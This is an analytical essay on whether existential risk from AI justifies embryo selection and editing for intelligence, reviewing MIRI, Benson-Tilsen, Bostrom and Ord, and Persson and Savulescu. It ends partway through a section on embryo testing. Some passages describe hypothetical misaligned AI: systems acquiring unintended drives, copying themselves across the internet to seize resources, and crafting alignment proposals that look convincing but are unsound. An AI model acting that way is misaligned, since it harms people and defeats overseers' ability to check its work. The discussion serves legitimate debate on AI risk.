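# Whether Existential Risk from AI Justifies Pursuing Human Intelligence Enhancement

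## The proposal and the argument from emergency

Human intelligence enhancement means raising people's cognitive ability by biological means, and current proposals focus on selecting or editing embryos. Its supporters have long cited health, prosperity and parents' freedom. Since about 2009, some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have also argued for it on the grounds that advanced AI may kill everyone or take control of the future from humans, that nobody alive seems able to prevent this, and that smarter people might. The emergency argument adds that the danger from AI is grave enough to outweigh the usual objections to enhancement.

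The mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who signs many of his essays TsviBT, is a leading advocate. Mother Jones (2026), in a critical article on the field, reports that he spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe, and came to think that neither he nor anyone else was clever enough to solve the problem. In late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to build a case for editing human embryos. Some people who finance AI, including Peter Thiel, Sam Altman and Marc Andreessen, also fund the wider embryo industry, but investing in an embryo company does not imply endorsing the emergency argument. The embryo-editing startups Preventive and Manhattan Genomics say they aim only to prevent disease.

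### Why some researchers fear advanced AI

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. In a Carnegie Endowment podcast, *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), MIRI's president, Nate Soares, explained why AI might pose such a risk. The leading AI companies want systems that outperform people at every mental task. Their engineers run a process that adjusts a vast quantity of numbers until the system performs well, instead of writing the system line by line. They understand this process far better than the system it produces, so the system may end up with drives that nobody intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a system much more capable than people would compete with them for resources. On Soares's account, people would die as a side effect, much as ants die when builders put up a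 skyscraper.

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. Soares thinks it is harder than ordinary engineering because engineers usually learn from failure. Researchers can find out why an alignment method failed on a weak system and try again, but they may not get a second attempt if it fails on a system that can copy itself across the internet and take control of the world's resources.

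Experts accept some parts of this case more widely than others. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes philanthropic grants with money from the investor Jaan Tallinn, quotes a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include heads of major AI companies and some of the most cited researchers in the field. Jon Bateman, the podcast's host, suggested to Soares that the field shares roughly half of his case. The other half, that nobody can solve alignment from where research now stands and that development must stop, is a minority position. Soares replied that anyone who expects a 25 percent chance of catastrophe already has reason to want a stop, since no city would keep a bridge open on those odds. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* takes the risk seriously but judges it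 less pressing than the most worried researchers do, and recommends that policymakers spend most of their time on more urgent problems with AI. These differences matter to the emergency argument because someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one percent and someone who thinks it nearly certain could both sign the extinction statement, yet they would permit very different measures to reduce the risk.

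### Selecting and editing embryos

Both techniques begin with in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which a clinic fertilizes eggs outside the body. According to Mother Jones, patients in 44 percent of IVF cycles already screen the embryos for extra chromosomes and for single-gene disorders such as Tay-Sachs. Embryo selection for intelligence extends this practice. The clinic tests several embryos and implants the one with the preferred polygenic score, a prediction that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. The company Nucleus sells such predictions, including for IQ, for a few thousand dollars on top of the cost of IVF. A 2019 calculation put the average gain from choosing among five embryos at only about 2.5 IQ points.

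Embryo selection can only choose among the embryos a couple has produced. Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, and the resulting person can pass the change on to their children. Gene therapy for a patient already born alters only some of the body's cells, and the changes are not inherited. The biophysicist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited, and China sent him to prison for three years. China, the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia all prohibit editing for reproduction, though new Chinese rules in 2025 left open the possibility of work on reproductive cells under state oversight. The proposal includes both selection, which is already sold commercially, and editing, which is a crime in many countries, so an argument strong enough to justify selection may fall well short of justifying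 editing.

The advocates' larger hopes rest on iterated embryo selection, which nobody has yet carried out in humans. A laboratory could create a batch of embryos, keep those with the best scores, derive stem cells from them, and grow those cells into new eggs and sperm, known as stem-cell-derived gametes. It would then combine the gametes into another batch of embryos and repeat the cycle. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Iterated embryo selection*, the method is attractive because it fits several generations of selection into a fraction of the time one person takes to grow up, and the main technical obstacle is making the gametes.

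### From a forecasting website to a grant round

The technique was linked to AI early on. Carl Shulman, later a research fellow at MIRI, described it in *What is multi-generational in vitro embryo selection?* (2009), a page on the website The Uncertain Future. The site asked visitors to estimate the chances of various technological developments, including human-level AI, and then worked out what their answers implied. Shulman may not have been the first to have the idea, since a commenter in the online discussion *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection* traced it to a 1998 paper by Haley and Visscher on using genetic markers in breeding. The discussion was about an article by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who had arrived at the same procedure independently and named it "in vitro eugenics".

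In October 2013 MIRI announced a paper by Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. MIRI's *New Paper* said that iterated embryo selection might be one of only two ways of amplifying intelligence enough to shift the odds of getting safe AI before the dangerous kind. The other was whole brain emulation, which means running a scanned brain on a computer. MIRI did not say that the shift would be for the better. A smarter humanity might be wiser about AI, or might simply build it sooner. The paper itself, *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), opened instead with the importance of intelligence to people's fortunes, national economies and scientific progress. Shulman and Bostrom expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years, and much larger ones if stem-cell-derived gametes became usable in humans.

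MIRI had been hesitant about enhancement, but its best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, came to advocate it. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares argue that today's researchers cannot reliably tell a real solution to alignment from one that merely looks convincing. They think people somewhat smarter than Einstein might learn to, and that such people would have ordinary human motives, which no one knows how to give a machine. Chase Denecke and Ben Korpan reached a similar conclusion, writing in a widely read 2023 essay that everyone's life depended on whether a few hundred engineers and mathematicians could work out how to control advanced AI. They founded Bootstrap Bio, a company openly interested in modifying intelligence, which has since closed for lack of funds.

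Benson-Tilsen's November 2025 essay, *HIA and X-risk part 1*, makes the fullest case that enhancement would lower the risk. ("HIA" stands for human intelligence amplification, his preferred term.) Its first reason is that Yudkowsky thinks so. A sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, lists ways enhancement could raise the risk. For example, very intelligent people might speed up exploratory AI research, which depends more on difficult ideas than on huge data centres and which regulators would struggle to detect. By 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had opened a grant round of $2–4 million for human self-enhancement, citing the danger that AI could replace the human species. Benson-Tilsen was among those recommending recipients. The fund wrote of people keeping pace with AI economically and ecologically, whereas Benson-Tilsen and Yudkowsky want people able to work out how to build AI safely,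 or how to do without it.

### The argument in six premises

Spelled out in full, the emergency argument runs as follows.

1. Advanced AI poses a grave existential risk.
2. Much more intelligent people, in sufficient numbers, would reduce that risk.
3. Selecting or editing embryos can raise intelligence by enough to produce such people.
4. An enhanced cohort, meaning a group of people born in the same period after selection or editing for intelligence, can grow up and do the necessary work in time.
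5. No less objectionable means would reduce the risk as well.
6. The objections that remain weigh less than the reduction in risk.

Therefore, people are justified in pursuing intelligence enhancement despite those objections.

Yudkowsky and Soares come close to stating the last two premises. They write that the practical and ethical issues "have to be weighed against the cost of letting superintelligence kill us all", provided that no other solution looks similarly promising. They are also very uncertain whether the plan would work, and regard it as one of several options that deserve investment. If the claim is only that enhancement has some chance of helping, premises 2 to 4 become easier to accept but premise 6 becomes harder, because the objections are then weighed against a somewhat better chance of human survival rather than survival itself. Any harm to the first edited children, meanwhile,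 would fall on particular people and could come decades before that benefit.

Assuming larger gains in intelligence also strengthens premise 2 but makes premise 4 harder to defend. Even supporters do not agree on what counts as "enough" in premise 3. In his sequel, Benson-Tilsen envisions gains of roughly 30 to 50 IQ points. His earlier survey, *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), set the goal at many people seven standard deviations above the mean, which is 105 points above average on the usual IQ scale and, by his estimate, a level reached by one person in a trillion. A higher target depends more on laboratory techniques that do not yet exist for humans, and the first such children would be born later.

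Benson-Tilsen grants in his *FAQ* (2026) that embryo methods are almost useless if dangerous AI arrives within 15 years. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the plan cannot run alongside continued AI development. They first want an AI halt, meaning an enforced stop to the development of more powerful AI, usually by international agreement. Yet a halt that worked would remove much of the emergency. They come close to admitting this in their supplement, where they propose that people who disagree about enhancement cooperate on a halt now and argue about whether to ban or subsidize enhancement once the immediate danger has passed. Benson-Tilsen replies that halts are imperfect and only buy time, so work on a lasting solution should begin at once. He may well be right, but he is then describing a danger that unfolds over decades rather than an immediate emergency.

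Premise 5 depends on the alternatives. Making adults smarter would avoid the long wait for children to grow up, and adults can consent to the risks. Benson-Tilsen says in the *FAQ* that he would probably join an adult programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project if one existed. He prefers embryos because billions of living people already supply evidence about which genes are associated with intelligence, while adult research would require slow experiments on brains that have lost much of their early flexibility, with no clear method in view. These are serious scientific reasons to think the embryo route looks more feasible, but premise 5 requires more than feasibility. The comparison also assumes that adult research stays poorly funded, which a large donor or a government could change.

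The other obvious alternative is to put more effort into alignment. A commenter, Riccardo Zucco, urged this in reply to *New cause area*, a post in which Benson-Tilsen made his case to effective altruists in March 2026. Benson-Tilsen answered that, after about a decade on the problem, he believed extra resources would achieve next to nothing at present. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect AI to solve alignment for people either, since an AI able to do so would already be dangerous and researchers could not check its answer. Premise 5 therefore relies on a pessimism about alignment that much of the field does not share. A reader who thinks current methods have a fair chance of working has less reason to seek an exceptional remedy.

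### What the objections are

Premise 6 has to account for whatever remains of five common objections. The first is safety, since intelligence involves many poorly understood stretches of DNA and an editing error could pass to later generations. The second concerns the child, who cannot consent to the procedure and might grow up burdened by a task that others chose. The third is coercion. A commenter writing as titotal objected to Benson-Tilsen's post that the inventors of a technique do not control its use, and a government or an anxious society could make an optional procedure obligatory. The fourth is that inequality might harden into something like a hereditary caste if the rich bought enhancement first. Finally, the history of eugenics, which includes forced sterilization in the United States and mass murder in Nazi Germany, gives people grounds to distrust any project for improving human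 heredity.

### Adding a reason and overriding an objection

One can believe that AI risk counts in favour of enhancement without believing that it overrides these objections. Suppose that editing caused a serious illness in one child in fifty. If reducing the danger from AI is just one more benefit, like better health or faster science, we should wait for a safer method, because the child's safety matters as much as it usually does. Someone who thinks the danger overrides the objection would go ahead now and accept that some children will become ill in order to protect everyone else. The two views recommend the same thing once the objections have been met, that is, when the method is safe, parents choose freely and ordinary families can afford it.

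Most of the prominent advocates say they are in this last position, or could be. Yudkowsky and Soares call modest enhancement "a net-positive technology on its own terms". Benson-Tilsen told his critics that enhancement would be a very good intervention even if AI posed no existential risk. In the same post, he sympathized with the complaint that nobody should do something so strange purely because of existential risk, and he called pursuing a controversial and risky technology for such abstract reasons "a pretty fraught stance". But he argued that the technology can benefit nearly everyone, and that its developers can therefore proceed ethically from start to finish. In *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see*, on the 2026 grant round, he gave disease prevention as a separate and strong justification.

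People who reason like this do not need the full emergency argument, and it would be unfair to hold them to premise 6. However, preventing disease is a reason to develop the tools, not proof that anyone should use them to select for intelligence, even though Benson-Tilsen describes the tools as almost identical for both purposes apart from the genes involved. The danger from AI also creates a deadline, which concern for health and prosperity does not, and much of Benson-Tilsen's case for funding concerns the value of getting results in 40 years instead of 50. Haste puts the most strain on safety testing and public consent, so the AI argument can create pressure to override the objections even when its author does not want to.

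Critics dispute the independent grounds. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-therapy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Mother Jones that embryo editors deceive themselves and the public when they invoke genetic disease, and that their real purpose is "baby improvement". Another commenter on the March 2026 post, writing as huw, doubted that anyone in the effective altruism movement could discuss the subject without doing harm, given its links to racial oppression. If such objections hold, the claim that enhancement is good on its own terms fails, and an advocate who still wanted to go ahead because of AI would then have to defend the override.

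## Whether smarter people would lower the risk from AI

The danger from AI can override the objections to enhancement only if enhancement would reduce that danger, and it might not. Raising human ability would help the many researchers who make AI more powerful as well as the much smaller number who try to make it safe. The second premise of the emergency argument therefore depends on which group would gain more and on what the additional clever people would choose to work on.

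### Which research would speed up more

In October 2013, MIRI called the net effect of iterated embryo selection unclear. It worried that a smarter population would supply a larger AI workforce, and that this would speed up research on AI in general more than research on safe AI, because general research is easier to divide into parts that people can work on at the same time.

The possibility most favourable to enhancement that researchers around the institute were weighing at the time was that safe AI might require a large team of people with IQs above 200, while people with IQs of 130 to 170 could build dangerous AI after a few more decades of trial and error on bigger computers. In that case humanity would have no chance without smarter people or emulated brains. The sceptical reply was that people in the 130–170 range could probably build safe AI in 50 to 150 years, provided they worked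 on the right problems and did not have to race against the easier task of building unsafe AI. If they failed, a lack of rationality and philosophical skill would be a more likely reason than a lack of IQ. Nobody has a way to test either estimate, but if the reply is right, enhancement would have to improve rationality and philosophical skill, and selecting for IQ would help little.

Enhancement would clearly favour safety if only safety researchers had it, but keeping a powerful technique secret looks very hard. The one workable way of limiting access that came up in 2013 was grim. A method that carried, say, a 10 percent chance of cancer might attract people devoted to making AI safe and deter everyone else. Even that would fail for embryos, because the devotion would not belong to the person bearing the risk. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen assumes that the technology will be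 open to everyone, because he thinks restricting it is largely infeasible and ethically fraught.

If everyone can use it, enhancement speeds up science and economic growth generally. The effect on AI risk depends on whether faster growth makes the world better or worse at making AI safe. The sceptical view in 2013 was that it makes the world worse at this, because growth funds computers and staff, which AI research can absorb quickly, while conceptual work on safety mostly needs years. Smarter people might also notice the danger more often, and AI design might come to depend more on understanding and less on raw computing power, but these two benefits seemed probably small.

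Suppose, for illustration, that at present rates dangerous AI is 30 years away and a reliable method of alignment is 60 years away. If enhancement doubles the speed of both, they arrive in 15 and 30 years. Dangerous AI still comes first, and the world has 15 fewer years to agree on a halt. Alignment would come first only if enhancement sped it up by more than twice as much as it sped up AI development. Benson-Tilsen also argues that an equal boost to both fields brings the bad outcome closer.

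In his sequel, he lists every reason he can think of for expecting enhancement to backfire. He considers many of them untrue or wrongly emphasized, though some give him pause. One of the most substantial is that extra brainpower would help AI capabilities research more than alignment research. Capabilities researchers have plenty of experiments to run and can see at once whether an idea works. Their ideas also combine well, so a new training method can improve many different systems. Alignment researchers have less evidence to work from, because most of the important problems will appear only in systems that do not exist yet. Much of their progress consists of learning which solutions cannot work. Newcomers have to absorb those lessons before contributing anything, so the work is hard to speed up by dividing it among more people.

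Benson-Tilsen's first essay gives the best answer to this. People trying to build powerful AI can learn from failed attempts, since these leave everyone alive. But those who want the first very powerful system to be safe may get only one attempt, so they have to work out in advance what others can learn by experiment. That takes theory and foresight, which depend heavily on intelligence. He thinks most ambitious good outcomes are like this. An attacker with a knife already knows enough to cut someone open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, how deeply, and what to do afterwards, so extra intelligence should help the surgeon more.

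Both arguments can be right, because they concern different people. In the sequel, Benson-Tilsen suggests that alignment benefits most from a few extremely able people and gets no special advantage from many who are somewhat brighter than average, whereas research on more capable AI can use them all. If so, the second premise is more plausible for very large gains in intelligence than for modest ones. This weakens the case for enhancement, because modest gains will probably come first. The 2.5 IQ points gained by choosing among five embryos are too few to matter either way. But a method that gave millions of people 15 points, and nobody much more, would on this account give AI companies many more able recruits and do rather little for alignment.

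### The reversal test

Benson-Tilsen also makes a much shorter argument, taken from moral philosophy. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) asked why so many people expect bad results from raising intelligence, even by a medically safe method. They suspected status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the existing one. Psychologists have found this bias in many settings. In one study, researchers offered Californian electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers used to reliable service, 60.2 percent preferred what they had, and 5.7 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group was receiving. In that second group, 58.3 percent preferred their own service, and 5.8 percent chose the reliable one. It is unlikely that both groups happened to have the service that suited them.

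To apply the test, we ask someone who thinks that raising intelligence would have bad consequences overall whether lowering it would have good ones. Most people say no, which commits them to the view that humanity is at a local optimum, where a small step in either direction makes things worse. Few points on a typical curve are local optima, so it would be quite a coincidence if human intelligence had stopped at one. Anyone who believes it did needs to explain why.

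Bostrom and Ord accept that there is sometimes good reason to think a trait is already near its best value. For example, evolution has probably brought the ratio of heart size to body size close to its optimum. They doubt that it has done the same for intelligence, because large brains once had disadvantages that have since shrunk. They used scarce food, and babies with big heads were dangerous to deliver. Bostrom and Ord also consider the difficulties of transition, such as rewriting school curricula, and the risk of unknown consequences, and conclude that neither is a strong enough reason to reject enhancement.

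Benson-Tilsen applies the test to AI. He argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce existential risk, and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best one for avoiding it, so more intelligence would probably reduce the risk. He adds that this is not really a proof.

The first line of argument is the weak one. Bostrom and Ord ask about consequences as a whole, and almost everyone agrees that a less intelligent humanity would be worse off overall. There is no such agreement about the risk from AI alone. Bostrom and Ord rightly point out that a tribe of Australopithecus debating whether to acquire the intellect of modern humans could never have foreseen literature, science or humour, but the tribe was also in no danger from AI. Someone who thinks that this danger rises with intelligence all the way from Australopithecus to the present believes that less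 intelligence would be safer in this one respect and worse in most others. The reversal test doesn't challenge that view, because it doesn't assume that humanity happens to be at the optimum.

Benson-Tilsen could reply that the computers, published methods and money already exist, so a less intelligent humanity starting from here would keep developing AI, but less carefully. That may well be true, but it is a claim about how today's AI industry would behave, and supporting it requires the kind of evidence that the test was meant to make unnecessary.

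The size of the proposed change is another difficulty. Bostrom and Ord say in a footnote that their test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum. Benson-Tilsen has in mind gains of 30 to 50 points, and only gains of about that size would do much for alignment. His sequel also offers the kind of explanation the test requires, which is that laws, social norms and professional habits have adapted to people as they are, and ability could change faster than they can adjust. Bostrom and Ord answer worries about transition by noting that the harms happen once while the benefits are permanent. This is convincing for school curricula but much less so for a catastrophe, because a single one could outweigh those benefits.

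Bostrom and Ord have a second version of the test that is harder to reject. In it, a poison enters the water supply and slightly damages everyone's brain, and doctors restore people's intelligence with a permanent gene therapy. Years later the poison begins to disappear, and people are about to become smarter than they ever were. Surely nobody would add more poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the same improvement would have been welcome without the poison. Most readers will agree, but they will be thinking about medicine, education and everything else that intelligence is good for, so their agreement is not evidence that smarter people would lower the risk from AI.

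Bostrom and Ord establish that anyone counting the new dangers from enhancement must also count the existing dangers it would reduce. More intelligent people might contain pandemics better, or anticipate threats that nobody has yet thought of. Enhancement could therefore in principle lower existential risk overall, even if it somewhat increased the risk from AI. This gives little support to the emergency argument, however, because that argument's urgency comes from AI.

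### If harming is easier than helping

The best-known philosophical argument on the other side shares a premise with Benson-Tilsen's. *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (Persson and Savulescu 2011) restates and defends the argument, which the two first made in a 2008 paper on the perils of cognitive enhancement. The argument starts from the claim that doing great harm is much easier than doing equal good. Any driver could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but few drivers ever have the opportunity to save that many. Staying alive depends on many conditions holding at once, and disrupting one of them can be enough to end a life.

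Their next steps concern numbers. Scientific progress puts the means of mass destruction into more and more hands, and cognitive enhancement would speed that progress up. In a huge population at least a few people will be wicked enough to use them. Persson and Savulescu expect that perhaps millions of people will acquire the power to destroy life on Earth this century, and they list AI among the means. They conclude that cognitive enhancement makes things worse in one respect until there is effective moral enhancement, by which they mean biological methods of strengthening altruism and the sense of justice. (They would make it compulsory, which raises difficulties of its own.)

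The danger to the world can grow simply because more people are able to destroy it, even if nobody becomes more wicked. Suppose that a million people each have that power, and that each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of using it over some period. The world then has about a 37 percent chance of surviving. If ten million people have the power, that chance falls to about one in 22,000.

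Persson and Savulescu think enhancement is dangerous because causing harm is easy, and Benson-Tilsen thinks it is useful for the same reason. They disagree about who is held back by a lack of ability. Benson-Tilsen assumes that people who might cause a disaster already know enough, and that only those trying to prevent one need better ideas. Persson and Savulescu assume that many potential wrongdoers still lack the necessary knowledge and will get it from scientific progress. For AI, the answer depends on what it takes to build a dangerous system. If it takes an enormous data centre, very few organizations can do it, and making citizens smarter would not increase that number. Brilliant theorists are the people most likely to have ideas that would make it possible on ordinary computers, and if they did, Persson and Savulescu's argument would apply.

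Benson-Tilsen also replies that widespread enhancement would strengthen the law-abiding majority too. Most people do not want anyone to take reckless risks with AI, and if everyone becomes more capable, so does the public that has to restrain the reckless. He says this depends on broad access, since a small enhanced minority might escape control. His own sequel casts doubt on the argument, however. Regulating AI is mostly a matter of explaining the danger, negotiating rules and resisting lobbyists, and he observes there that this takes time and legwork more than brilliant ideas. The voters and officials who do this work will also mostly have been born too early to benefit from enhancement.

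A more basic mismatch is that Persson and Savulescu write mainly about malice, whereas Soares and Yudkowsky fear that people with ordinary motives will build an AI system they do not understand. Harris's *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) objects that moral enhancement must itself consist largely of cognitive enhancement, and that Persson and Savulescu ignore the harm done by incompetence and stupidity. They replied that they had discussed negligence and had never claimed wickedness was the only problem. That is fair, but an advocate of cognitive enhancement can still point out that kinder engineers would cause a disaster if they could not tell a safe system from an unsafe one.

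Harris read the pair as wanting to put cognitive enhancement on hold until moral enhancement was ready. They denied this and asked why humanity could not pursue both. They had little choice, since finding a biological means of moral improvement would take a great deal of science. Fenton (2010) had already argued in *The perils of failing to enhance* that the wicked may misuse research if it continues, but that the moral remedy will never arrive if it stops. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, likewise conclude that the 2008 proposal threatens the development of moral enhancement.

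Fenton's other objection matters more here. Persson and Savulescu had compared scientific progress to a lottery that only someone almost crazy would enter, with a 2 percent chance of a small gain and a 1 percent chance of losing everything. Fenton replies that they understate the gain, which could be very large for people living with disease or failing crops, and that they treat staying out of the lottery as safe. If humanity is already heading for disaster, and her example is climate change, then by declining to enhance people it may lose its best chance of avoiding it.

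Anyone who accepts the first premise of the emergency argument will think this applies even more strongly to AI. But AI differs from climate change in who might add to the problem. Cleverer engineers might invent better batteries, and would be unlikely to invent new ways of releasing unwanted carbon. With AI, the same people might develop both the safeguards and the dangerous systems. Fenton shows that refusing to enhance people has risks, which Persson and Savulescu had neglected, but she does not show that enhanced people would work on reducing the risk from AI rather than adding to it.

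### Wisdom and IQ

The worry about clever but reckless people perhaps rests on too narrow an idea of intelligence. Carter and Gordon's *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* argues that cognitive and moral enhancement cannot be separated as cleanly as Persson and Savulescu's argument requires. According to the paper, cognitive enhancement aims at cognitive flourishing, which takes more than a large stock of knowledge. Its example is a man named Derek, who memorizes sports statistics until he can barely hold a conversation or make an everyday decision. He knows more facts than most people, but his mind is not in a good state because he lacks wisdom. Wisdom is also a moral good, since nobody can live well without knowing how, and most philosophers who write about it consider it incompatible with wickedness. If cognitive enhancement properly includes wisdom, it makes people morally better and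 is less dangerous than Persson and Savulescu suppose.

This may be a good account of what enhancement ought to mean, but it doesn't change what laboratories can select for. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that in practice people will increase whatever kind of intelligence they can easily measure, which means IQ. Wisdom has no equivalent test, and so no large body of genetic data exists about it. Carter and Gordon's argument therefore offers little reassurance about embryo selection. By their standard, choosing embryos for predicted IQ might not count as cognitive enhancement.

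Benson-Tilsen illustrates the resulting fear with an analogy. A three-year-old who suddenly gained an adult's strength would be dangerous unless the child also gained an adult's self-control. Similarly, if humanity is already in danger because it pursues technology with more skill than wisdom, adding only skill makes the imbalance worse. One reader of his sequel called this the strongest argument against the project.

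Carter and Gordon make the more practical suggestion of starting from the threat, rather than asking whether an enhancement is cognitive or moral. One can ask which human traits do most to cause the threat and which would do most to reduce it, and then consider the risks of altering them. Low intelligence is not an obvious main cause of the risk from AI, since the people building the most advanced systems are exceptionally able. If they are making a mistake, overconfidence, rivalry and the attraction of money are at least as likely to explain it, and IQ tests measure none of these. Intelligence might still be among the traits that would do most to reduce the risk, but advocates of enhancing it have to show that it is.

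### Whether smarter people would hold back

Benson-Tilsen argues that even the people who lead AI research do not want to die, and that they would stop if they really understood what they were building. More intelligent people, he says, grasp the implications of abstract facts more quickly. In the first weeks of a pandemic, someone who understands exponential growth is frightened by a thousand cases, while others see only a small number. People can talk themselves out of a distant danger much more easily than an immediate one, and he thinks that how immediate a danger feels depends partly on how well one understands it. Most people would recoil at once from a needle that had just been in an HIV-positive patient because, although they cannot see the virus, they know enough about infection to be afraid.

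Someone who fears a needle because they understand its danger gives up nothing by recoiling from it. An AI company that stops gives up money and prestige, and may expect a rival to build the same system a few months later. The heads of several major AI companies have signed the statement on extinction and carried on. They may not have fully taken in what they signed, but it seems at least as likely that they understand the danger quite well and see no advantage in stopping alone. In that case, greater intelligence would help only if it also made people better at reaching and enforcing agreements.

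A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, and noted that almost all of them, including the mathematician Terence Tao, are not trying to do anything about existential risk from AI. The commenter argued that ten years ago one could have said these people had never thought about the risk, but that strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter and act accordingly, now seems to have surprisingly little to do with intelligence. The number of people is uncertain, and revised estimates in the same discussion ranged from about 1 million to 7.5 million, but the argument works with any of these figures.

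This reasoning assumes that neglecting the risk is a mistake. Some of the millions of very intelligent people who neglect it may have examined the case for catastrophe and found it weak, and anyone who agrees with them will see no fault in their judgement. Others have jobs and families and no obvious way to contribute. But anyone who makes the emergency argument believes the danger is grave, and so has to explain why so many of the most intelligent people alive are doing nothing about it. Psychologists have not settled whether higher intelligence brings better judgement. Keith Stanovich's research, which came up in the 2013 discussions, suggests that people can have high IQs without thinking rationally, but it covers only people within the normal range of intelligence, and there is no evidence about people more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived.

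The commenter thought the value of enhancement depended mostly on how much strategic competence an enhanced population would have. Benson-Tilsen said he was still thinking this through. His tentative answer is that strategic competence, like deep philosophical ability, empathy and the ability to organize large groups, requires high intelligence together with other traits that nobody has identified. A person who has those traits can achieve much more with a higher IQ, while a person without them can only partly compensate by being very clever and working very hard. This is plausible, and if it is right, the effect of an enhanced cohort depends on how many of its members have the other traits. Suppose that one person in a thousand has them. A cohort of 10,000 highly intelligent people would then include ten who might solve alignment or bring about a lasting agreement. Those ten could have a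 large effect, but many of the other 9,990 might go into AI research because it is interesting and well paid.

A large group of conspicuously brilliant people might influence the field without solving anything. Benson-Tilsen argues that if nearly all of them said advanced AI was too dangerous to build, today's researchers could no longer dismiss the warning as coming from anxious people less clever than themselves. He calls this "proof by intimidation". An advantage of this argument is that it does not depend on the worriers being right, since a group with better judgement might equally conclude that the danger was exaggerated, which would also be worth knowing. But the group's members could share the same errors. In his sequel, he imagines an early cohort that forms a close community, stops checking its own mistakes, and persuades everyone else to let it go ahead with AI.

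Greater prosperity might weaken the desire for AI. People say they want advanced AI because it would cure diseases, extend life and make everyone richer. If millions of human geniuses were already doing these things, Benson-Tilsen argues, there would be less reason to risk building it, and politicians would find the risk harder to justify. His *FAQ* suggests that visibly rapid progress towards enhancement might have some of this effect even before any of the enhanced children had grown up.

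Companies, however, build AI because they think they can, and because software that works all night and can be copied without limit would be cheaper than even the most gifted employee, not because they expect a shortage of geniuses. The prospect of enhanced humans could even speed up AI development rather than slow it down. Benson-Tilsen notes in the sequel that AI developers might hurry to finish before a smarter generation replaced or stopped them, and that governments might do the same if a rival country were enhancing its citizens. It is not clear which response would be more common. Enhanced people would also have to deliver the benefits before AI did, and AI has a long head start.

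Benson-Tilsen's general answer to such objections is that if society directs its cleverest people into dangerous work, that is itself a terrible problem, and solving it will take brainpower. He finds it a little insincere to object that enhancement would be misused and then make no effort to find out why society misuses talent. But critics can be right about a defect in society without devoting their lives to repairing it. The difficulty of repairing it also doesn't show that enhancement should come first. If society still leads able people into reckless work when the enhanced cohort grows up, the cohort's members will take up that work before they have had time to fix the problem.

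### When AI does the research

All of this assumes that humans do the thinking, but AI already does a growing share of research, including research on AI itself. This might suggest that human intelligence matters less every year, since an employer who can run a thousand copies of a capable system has little need for another thousand bright graduates.

The most common worry about enhancement is that people somewhat brighter than average would join the workforce making AI more powerful. If AI systems come to do that work anyway, the extra people would add little to the danger. But AI would equally replace them in the routine parts of alignment research, so modest enhancement would do less good as well as less harm.

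The case for very large gains in intelligence is different, because people still have to decide whether to trust what AI systems produce. That is easy when a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, since people can trust the proof without being as clever as whatever found it. Alignment researchers currently have no comparable way to check whether a system will behave well once it has the power to behave badly, and an AI with its own aims might design its proposals to look convincing. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want people who can tell real solutions from ones that are merely persuasive.

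Suppose that 5 percent of proposed solutions to alignment are sound, and that human reviewers accept 90 percent of the sound ones and 20 percent of the unsound ones. Only about 19 percent of the proposals they accept would be sound. If AI sped up research and produced ten times as many proposals of the same quality, that share would not change, and reviewers would approve their first unsound proposal sooner. Reviewers with better judgement, who accepted only 2 percent of the unsound proposals, would raise the share to about 70 percent.

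Faster research also makes judgement the bottleneck. If checking takes up a fifth of a project's time and AI does the rest instantly, the project goes only five times as fast, and all the remaining time is spent on checking. People who were exceptionally good at checking would then be more valuable than they are today, even though AI did most of the research.

This argument has two limits. First, AI can help check ideas as well as invent them. One system can search another's proposal for flaws, which is often easier than devising a solution. If researchers can build reliable checks out of systems they only partly trust, they may manage with the intelligence they have. Second, AI may become too advanced for any human to judge. A reviewer with an IQ of 170 might catch errors that a reviewer with an IQ of 130 would miss, but both could be unable to assess a system far more capable than either.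 Enhanced reviewers would be most useful while they could assess AI work that today's researchers could not. Nobody knows how long that period would last, and without an AI halt it could end while the first enhanced children were still very young.

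## How much intelligence could be added, and by what methods

Benson-Tilsen's best case for enhancement depends on a small number of extremely able people, and he hopes for gains of 30 to 50 IQ points. Clinics can already offer embryo selection, but it adds only a few points on average. Much larger gains would require repeated selection or editing, and both depend on steps that nobody has made work in humans.

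### Choosing among embryos

*Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* (Capalbo, de Wert and colleagues, 2024) describes how a clinic tests an embryo. Five to seven days after fertilization, an embryologist removes a few cells from the outer layer, which does not form the fetus. A laboratory reads some of the DNA in those cells, and often the parents' DNA, and software uses this data to reconstruct the embryo's genome. To calculate the polygenic score, the laboratory multiplies the number of copies of each variant by the variant's estimated effect and adds up the results. If the embryo with the best score fails to implant, the clinic transfers the next best.

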